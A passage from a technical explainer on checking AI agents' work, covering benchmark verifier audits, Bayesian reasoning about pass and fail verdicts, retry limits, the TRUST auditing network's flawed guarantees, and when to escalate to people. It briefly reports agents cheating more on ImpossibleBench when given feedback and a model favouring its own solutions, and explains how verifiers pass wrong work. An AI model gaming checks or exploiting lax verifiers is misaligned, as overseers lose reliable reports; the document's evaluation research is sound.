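|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench (customer service) | 58 | 0.787 | 0.726 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 138 | 0.720 | 0.693 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (command line) | 33 | 0.465 | 0.387 |
| TB-Science (research tasks) | 39 | 0.548 | 0.474 |

Veritas leads on all four benchmarks, but the margins are small and mostly come from single runs. With GPT-5.6-sol as the model, OpenAI's Codex software did better than Veritas on the three benchmarks where a comparison was possible.

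The additional information helped only when combined with the principles. On τ²-bench, removing the nine principles and keeping the rest lowered kappa from 0.787 to 0.250, well below the 0.563 that the same agent software reached without any additions. Without the principles, the agent wrote more checks, which rejected correct solutions more often. Even the complete system accepted only 45% of the reference solutions on Terminal-Bench.

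### Audits of official verifiers

Zhang and colleagues also planted errors to test the official verifiers. For 146 airline and banking tasks in τ²-bench, they created near misses, which should fail, by removing a step from the reference solution or changing one detail. They also created versions with harmless extra steps, which should still pass. The official verifier classified every version correctly on 89 tasks. On another 33, it accepted at least one near miss, and it rejected an average of only 53% of the near misses in those tasks.

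In the remaining 24 tasks, the reference solution changes nothing in the database, for instance because the right response is to refuse a request. On 23 of these, an agent that did nothing received full marks. The official verifiers never rejected a harmless variation, so their errors consist of accepting work they should have rejected, the opposite of the errors agent-written verifiers make.

The same audit shows how much a verifier's measured miss rate depends on which errors are planted. On SWE-bench Verified, Zhang and colleagues deleted one added line from the developers' fix in about 130 tasks. The official tests caught practically all of these faults, with a 95% upper bound of about 2% on the miss rate. These faults were easy to catch because a missing line is an obvious fault and the tests were written alongside the fix that contains it. SWE-ABS, however, rejected patches that had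 passed the official tests in half the tasks of the same benchmark.

A planted error may also be harmless. On Terminal-Bench, the official tests accepted 44 of 133 altered results, but the alterations were generic, such as multiplying a number by 1.1, and didn't always break the task. Someone has to check each accepted result before counting it as a miss.

Yin and colleagues audited the verifiers behind their own benchmark and removed 45 of 267 tasks because of confirmed faults. These included all 37 tasks from Terminal-Bench, 35 of them because the program that reads the test results counted skipped tests as passes. Their audit also includes a check, usable for any verifier, that the cases used to test it would expose three useless substitutes: one that accepts everything, one that rejects everything, and one that accepts only the reference solution. A verifier's good score on the test cases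 means little if these substitutes would score just as well.

### Using two checkers that disagree

Planted errors show how a verifier handles known cases. In normal use, nobody knows the right verdict in advance, but a second checker can help find problems in the outputs.

*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on errands across 35 simulated services such as email and calendars. In one example, the agent has to reply to an email to reschedule a family dinner. Two checkers examine the resulting state of the services, and an attempt has to pass both. A program tests fixed conditions, called assertions, such as whether the agent sent one reply in the right conversation. An LLM judge compares the agent's changes with those of a reference solution and allows for valid alternatives.

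Suppose the agent proposes the new time in one reply and adds a thank-you in another. An assertion that requires exactly one reply will fail the attempt, while the judge may pass it. A person who reads the task will see that it doesn't limit the number of emails and can change the assertion to require at least one reply. If the program passes an attempt that the judge fails, an assertion may be missing. For example, the agent may also have deleted an unrelated message, and no assertion checks for that.

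When the program and the LLM judge disagree, a reviewer knows where to look but not which of them is wrong. In audits of MultiVerse, the LLM judges agreed with human reviewers in 92% to 100% of cases. If a judge is wrong 8% of the time and the program 2% of the time, and their errors are independent, about four in five disagreements come from the judge's mistakes. Loosening an assertion whenever the judge objects would therefore do more harm than good.

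The method also misses errors that both checkers share, so reviewers should read a random sample of the attempts on which the two agree.

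## Deciding whether to accept, reject or escalate

Suppose an auditor has measured a verifier and found that it passes 98% of correct outputs and 20% of wrong ones. An agent now delivers 1,000 new outputs, of which 700 are correct. With these invented figures, the verdicts come out as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 686 | 60 | 746 |
| Fail | 14 | 240 | 254 |

Of the 746 outputs that pass, 60 (8%) are wrong. If the agent moves to harder work and gets only 300 of 1,000 outputs right, a verifier with the same error rates passes 294 correct outputs and 140 wrong ones, so 32% of the accepted outputs are wrong.

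Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same result in one step:

odds after the verdict = odds before × (chance of this verdict if correct ÷ chance of this verdict if wrong)

In the first case, the odds that an output is correct start at 7 to 3. A pass multiplies them by 0.98 ÷ 0.20 = 4.9, raising them to about 11 to 1. A failure multiplies them by 0.02 ÷ 0.80 = 1/40, lowering them to about 1 to 17. For this verifier, a failure is much stronger evidence than a pass.

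The auditor also needs to know the odds that an output is correct before taking the verdict into account. The most direct way to estimate these odds is to read a random sample of the agent's outputs, but the pass rate also gives an estimate. If a share *c* of the outputs is correct, the pass rate is 0.98*c* + 0.20(1 − *c*). A pass rate of 74.6% implies that 70% are correct, and a pass rate of 43.4% implies 30%. Estimating from the pass rate works only if the verifier's error rates are the same for the new outputs as for the outputs used to measure those rates.

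A false-accept rate of 20% may be far too optimistic for a segment audit. At most 17% of the wrong MATH answers that Yoshida and colleagues classified contained a faulty calculation. Suppose a program checks 1,000 answers, 300 of them wrong, and catches every faulty calculation while passing every correct answer. It catches 51 wrong answers and passes the other 249, so 26% of the answers that pass are wrong, compared with 30% before the check. The audit is still worth running because it finds 51 errors and takes almost no compute, but a pass adds little confidence. A pass adds much more on textbook engineering problems, where calculation slips are the most common error.

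### Adding a second check

In the first case, 60 of the 746 accepted outputs are wrong. If the auditor adds a second check that passes every correct output and catches 150 of the 300 wrong ones, the benefit depends on how many of those 60 it catches.

| The second check catches | Wrong outputs that pass both | Share of accepted outputs that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| half of the 60 that the first missed and half of the 240 it caught | 30 | 4.2% |
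| only outputs that the first had already caught | 60 | 8.0% |
| all 60 that the first missed, and 90 others | 0 | 0% |

Multiplying the two miss rates (20% × 50% = 10%) gives an estimate of 30 remaining errors. This estimate is correct for the top row, where the checks miss errors independently. In the middle row, an auditor who multiplies the rates will estimate that about 4% of the accepted outputs are wrong, when the true figure is 8%.

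The middle row covers two programs that charge 8% freight on the full $840, and two test suites that the same model wrote from the same misreading of the task. A second check is better if it uses different information, such as the supplier's terms. To find out which row applies, the auditor can run the second check on wrong outputs that the first check passed and count how many it catches.

### Retrying until something passes

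If each wrong attempt has a 5% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of 20 independent wrong attempts passes is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

An agent that can't do a task at all will therefore usually appear to have done it by the twentieth try.

The effect on a whole workload is less obvious. Imagine 100 coding tasks. On 70 of them, each of the agent's attempts has a 50% chance of being correct, and the other 30 are beyond it. The tests pass all correct code and 5% of wrong code, and the agent stops at its first pass. On average, the results are:

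| Attempts allowed | Correct solutions accepted | Wrong solutions accepted | Share of accepted solutions that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 3 | 8% |
| 5 | 65 | 10 | 13% |
| 20 | 67 | 23 | 25% |
| 100 | 67 | 33 | 33% |

Raising the limit from 5 attempts to 20 adds 2 correct solutions and 13 wrong ones. After 5 attempts, the agent has solved nearly all the tasks it can solve, so most later passes are on tasks it can't solve. If a wrong solution does as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is 5 attempts.

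Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan described this limit in 2024 in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. Because further sampling doesn't undo a false accept, a weak model with unlimited attempts may never match the accuracy of a strong model's first attempt. In the example, the weak model never gets more than 67 correct solutions, so it can't catch up with a model that solves 75 tasks on the first try.

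The argument assumes that each attempt starts afresh. In practice, agents often receive feedback between attempts, which can help or hurt. In ImpossibleBench, allowing several submissions with feedback raised both the cheating rate and the success rate on solvable tasks. In *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, Zhang and colleagues added review rounds or reviewers to their separate review, which raised average accuracy on Terminal-Bench by up to 3.5 percentage points. The agent got no feedback from the benchmark's own tests, which scored only the final result, so this gain can't come from retrying until those tests passed.

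An auditor should therefore record how many attempts came before a pass. Running held-back tests once at the end also helps. If these tests catch four in five wrong solutions, independently of the earlier tests, they reduce the 23 false accepts in the table to about 5.

### How TRUST combines its verdicts

In TRUST, several auditors of one type (programs, language models or people) vote on each segment, which passes if at least 66% of the votes are in favour. Each vote counts in proportion to the money the auditor has deposited, but the safety calculation gives all votes in a segment equal weight.

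In that calculation, an honest auditor votes wrongly with probability ε, and a share ρ of the auditors is malicious and always votes wrongly. A randomly chosen auditor therefore votes correctly with probability *s* = (1 − ρ)(1 − ε). If a segment has *k* auditors and needs *q* correct votes, the chance of getting them is

p = Σ C(k, j) sʲ (1 − s)ᵏ⁻ʲ, summed from j = q to j = k

where C(*k*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* auditors out of *k*. This is a shorter form of the formula in the whitepaper and gives the same values.

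The next step combines the segments. Each segment has a weight *w* and a result *B*, which is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. The trace passes the vote if

w₁B₁ + w₂B₂ + … ≥ β(w₁ + w₂ + …)

Huang and colleagues recommend a threshold β between 0.55 and 0.75, which they calculate will give more than 99.99% accuracy under their assumed error rates. They also require that every segment on the path from the goal to the final answer passes, that no contradiction remains unresolved, and that no root failure remains after repair.

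The whitepaper's own example of a human committee contains an error. It has five people, an honest error rate of 30% and 10% malicious voters, so *s* is 0.63, and four correct votes are needed. Huang and colleagues give the chance of passing a correct segment as 84.7%. Their formula gives

5 × 0.63⁴ × 0.37 + 0.63⁵ ≈ 0.39

A committee that needs four votes out of five to accept a segment would accept only about 7% of wrong segments, which makes a pass more trustworthy. But it would also reject 61% of correct segments, compared with 30% for a single honest reviewer.

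### What TRUST's guarantee covers

Huang and colleagues prove a result they call statistical safety, which limits the chance that a valid trace fails the audit. The theorem does not limit the chance that an invalid trace passes, which is the mistake users mostly need protection from. A network that approved every trace would satisfy the guarantee, because it would never fail a valid one. Huang and colleagues plotted a false-positive rate against the threshold in their 2025 paper, but the plot depends on the same assumed error rates.

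The weighted vote can pass a wrong trace even when every auditor votes correctly. In the crate order with the $62.70 slip, three of the four segments match when a program recomputes them from the agent's own inputs. With equal weights, the trace gets 75% of the vote, enough to pass at any threshold in the recommended range.

The rule about the path to the final answer would stop this trace because the freight charge is on that path. But the theorem covers only the weighted vote, and the path rule makes valid traces more likely to fail. In the integral example, language models check six nodes on the path. If each node has five auditors that are each wrong 5% of the time, and needs four votes to pass, a correct node passes 97.7% of the time. All six pass 87% of the time, so 13% of valid traces would fail.

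If programs are assumed to make no errors (ε = 0), the formula gives *p* = 1 for every segment that a program checks. But if a program passes 20% of incorrect segments, and five auditors run it on the same incorrect segment, there is a 20% chance that all five will be wrong. Treating their votes as independent would put the chance of four or more wrong votes at 0.7%. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis assumes independent errors, and suggest using language models from different families, but this would not make the errors of identical programs independent.

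Programs are meant to handle at least 60% of the items, so with equal weights and a threshold of 0.6, their passes alone could be enough for acceptance, even if the other auditors rejected every item they checked.

The proof of the whitepaper's main theorem also misapplies Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance that a sum of independent quantities falls far below its average. The correct version divides by the sum of the squared weights, as in the whitepaper's first statement of the inequality, but the proof divides by the much smaller variance. For ten equal segments that each pass 97.7% of the time and a threshold of 0.75, the correct version limits the failure rate to 36%, while the version in the proof limits it to less than 10⁻²⁰. The limit in the proof is false because the exact rate is about 0.12%.

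### TRUST's measured accuracy

Huang and colleagues (2025) tested TRUST on 200 solutions to professional-level questions, with labels for each reasoning step and final answer. TRUST was 72.4% accurate, compared with 68.7% for a majority vote of language models and 67.7% for the best single model. The unit of scoring is unclear, because 72.4% of 200 is not a whole number. If each solution counted once, TRUST's lead over majority voting would be about seven solutions, and its score would have a 95% margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

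The researchers also corrupted some of the auditors' votes. With 20% of the votes flipped, TRUST scored 63.4% and majority voting scored 61.4%. The paper reports that TRUST's advantage grows as more votes are corrupted, but in its figures the lead over majority voting shrinks from 3.7 points to 2.0.

Accuracy alone also doesn't show how many errors an audit catches. Huang and colleagues estimate that 70–85% of the segments in model reasoning are correct. An auditor who approved every segment without reading it would therefore be 70–85% accurate but would catch no errors.

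In another test, on 200 questions from four fields, TRUST's accuracy was 34.1%. The model GPT-OSS-20B reached 60.9% by itself, but it approved its own solutions at a rate 44 points higher than another model's. If the only possible verdicts were "valid" and "invalid", tossing a coin would have been right about half the time, yet Huang and colleagues present TRUST's result as accuracy without bias. Neither test gives a good reason to accept an output because TRUST has passed it.

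### Comparing programs with language models and people

*OpenComputer* (Wei, Ma et al., 2026) compares the verdicts of a program and an LLM judge with human verdicts on the same work. The benchmark has 1,000 tasks in 33 desktop applications, such as browsers and office software. For each task, the program checks the application's final state against about seven conditions on average. The LLM judge checks the same conditions using the agent's trace and screenshots instead.

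On 120 completed attempts, the program agreed with people 113 times, and the judge agreed with them 95 times. The judge tended to miss errors that are hard to see. For example, if an agent types two entries into one spreadsheet cell instead of two neighbouring cells, the screenshot may look right, but a program that reads the cells will find the mistake.

The judge did better on single checklist items than on whole tasks. It agreed with people on 92.2% of items, while the program agreed with them on 97.3%. A task passes only if all its items pass, so misjudging a few items can make many task verdicts wrong.

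The result is good evidence for reading the application's state when possible, but weaker evidence that programs judge better than language models, because the language model judge wasn't given that state. Wei and colleagues also left out 17 tasks whose requirements a program couldn't reliably check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram connects the right boxes.

The program had also benefited from repairs, which the researchers made with help from a less accurate checker, a language model. Before the repairs, the program agreed with people on 85.2% of the tasks, only about six points more than the judge. To find its faults, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the program's verdicts with the language model's. The two disagreed on 159 tasks. The program was wrong on 76 of these, and the researchers' automated procedure fixed 68 of those cases.

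In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, agents rarely checked their work unprompted. After a turn in which they edited files, they ran a recognised checking command before the next edit only 6–14% of the time. On Terminal-Bench, refusing an agent's first attempt to finish and telling it to continue raised accuracy by 2.1 to 6.0 percentage points on average, depending on the wording and timing, and cost 60–76% more. A separate reviewer that returned specific findings raised accuracy by 5.9 to 9.5 points and cost 13–25% more. It is therefore better to send the agent the exact mismatch or test log when an output fails a check than to send a bare rejection.

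These gains don't show how often a reviewer's approval is wrong, so they can't replace the error rates in Bayes' rule. Test scores can also differ from what people prefer. Telling GLM-5.2 to verify its work improved its results on both coding benchmarks. But on 18 visual and interactive tasks, such as building a playable game, human raters preferred the versions it made without those instructions by a net 8 percentage points.

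*VReAct* (Afoud and Wu, 2026) proposes running program-based checks first, because they take almost no compute, and having a language model review only what passes them. A controller outside the agent enforces every verdict and limits the number of retries. When the retries run out, the system returns no answer and reports which stage failed, so that a person who takes over knows where to start.

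Their pilot used questions that require four facts in sequence. One asks for the son of an Italian navigator, and the agent can identify the navigator only after finding someone else's birthplace and the continent it is on. Versions of the agent without verification answered none of ten questions, and every run hit a limit on steps or tokens. The version with verification but no separate planning stage answered eight of ten and declined the other two. Programs made eight of the nine corrections the researchers observed.

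The pilot had only 47 runs on five questions, with a small model. The verified versions also had other controls, for example on repeated actions, and Afoud and Wu acknowledge that they can't separate the effects. The LLM judge was the same model that had done the work, so its single correction is a poor guide to what a stronger judge would add. The pilot supports giving agents a way to decline, but it is too small to show how many errors the checks miss.

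### Code that nobody can run

Sometimes an auditor can't run the code, perhaps because it needs special hardware or a customer's private database. Someone then has to judge the code by reading it.

*Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) tests whether a language model can predict, without running any code, if two patches would give the same test results. In one pair, written for a Django issue, the first patch calls a function named `format()`. With ordinary reasoning, a model treats this as Python's built-in function and predicts that the patch works. But the file defines its own `format()`, which behaves differently, so the patch would stop with an error. The paper's method exposes this error by making the model trace each function to its definition before drawing a conclusion.

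*Agentic Interpretation* (2026) has a language model gather evidence from the code, then uses fixed rules to decide whether that evidence is enough for a verdict. The same evidence always leads to the same verdict, which makes the decision easier to audit. But if the model has misread the code, the rules will apply to false evidence.

A verdict that an LLM reaches by reading code without running it is an LLM judgement, even when it predicts a test result. The record should say "not run", and the LLM should cite the lines behind each conclusion so that someone else can check it. It is often possible to run part of the code, such as the freight function without the ordering system around it.

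### When to involve a person

A review is worth its cost if

chance that the output is wrong × share of errors the reviewer catches × cost of an error > cost of the review

If a review costs $10, the high end of Huang and colleagues' estimate for a human check, and the reviewer catches every error, the break-even point depends on how many accepted outputs are wrong. If 8% are wrong, the review pays for itself when an error would cost more than about $124. If 32% are wrong, the break-even point falls to $31. If the reviewer catches only 70% of errors, the break-even point at the 8% error rate rises to about $178.

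Irreversible actions, such as deleting files or sending payments, need a check before they happen. In Huang and colleagues' tests, requiring the network's approval for sensitive actions reduced the rate of harmful actions from 8.2% to 0.4% and raised task success from 67.3% to 71.8%. The average delay was 340 milliseconds. Huang and colleagues estimate that a human check takes at least a minute, so people must have reviewed very few of these actions.

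Deciding what to do with an output that fails a check also takes judgement. In the first invented example, only 14 of the 254 rejected outputs were correct. But in Dobrovolskii and colleagues' comparison, more than half of the patches that failed the old tests were probably correct, because those tests required things the task didn't mention.

In the table below, an error is cheap if it would cost less than the break-even point and expensive if it would cost more.

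| Output | Result | Checkable share or test quality | If an error is cheap | If an error is expensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculation | all segments match | most steps recomputed, formulas compared with the source | accept | accept once a person has confirmed the inputs and assumptions |
| Calculation | all segments match | few steps recomputed, or formulas known only from the agent | have a separate model read the rest | escalate |
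| Calculation | mismatch too large for rounding | any | return the segment and recheck everything that depends on it | do the same, then have a person review the correction |
| Code | all tests pass | tests check the change and have caught planted faults | accept | accept once a person has read the patch and checked its security |
| Code | all tests pass | no test checks the change, or only the agent's own tests do | add a test or have a separate model review the patch | escalate |
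| Code | a stable test of existing behaviour fails | the task doesn't ask for that behaviour to change | reject and return the log | reject and return the log |
| Code | only new tests fail | tests require something the task doesn't state | correct the tests and rerun them | escalate |
| Code | not run | none | have a separate model read it and cite the relevant lines | hold it until someone can run it, or escalate |
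| Either | passes after many attempts | any | run a held-back check once | run a held-back check once, then escalate |
| Either | two checks disagree | any | examine the disputed point | escalate |
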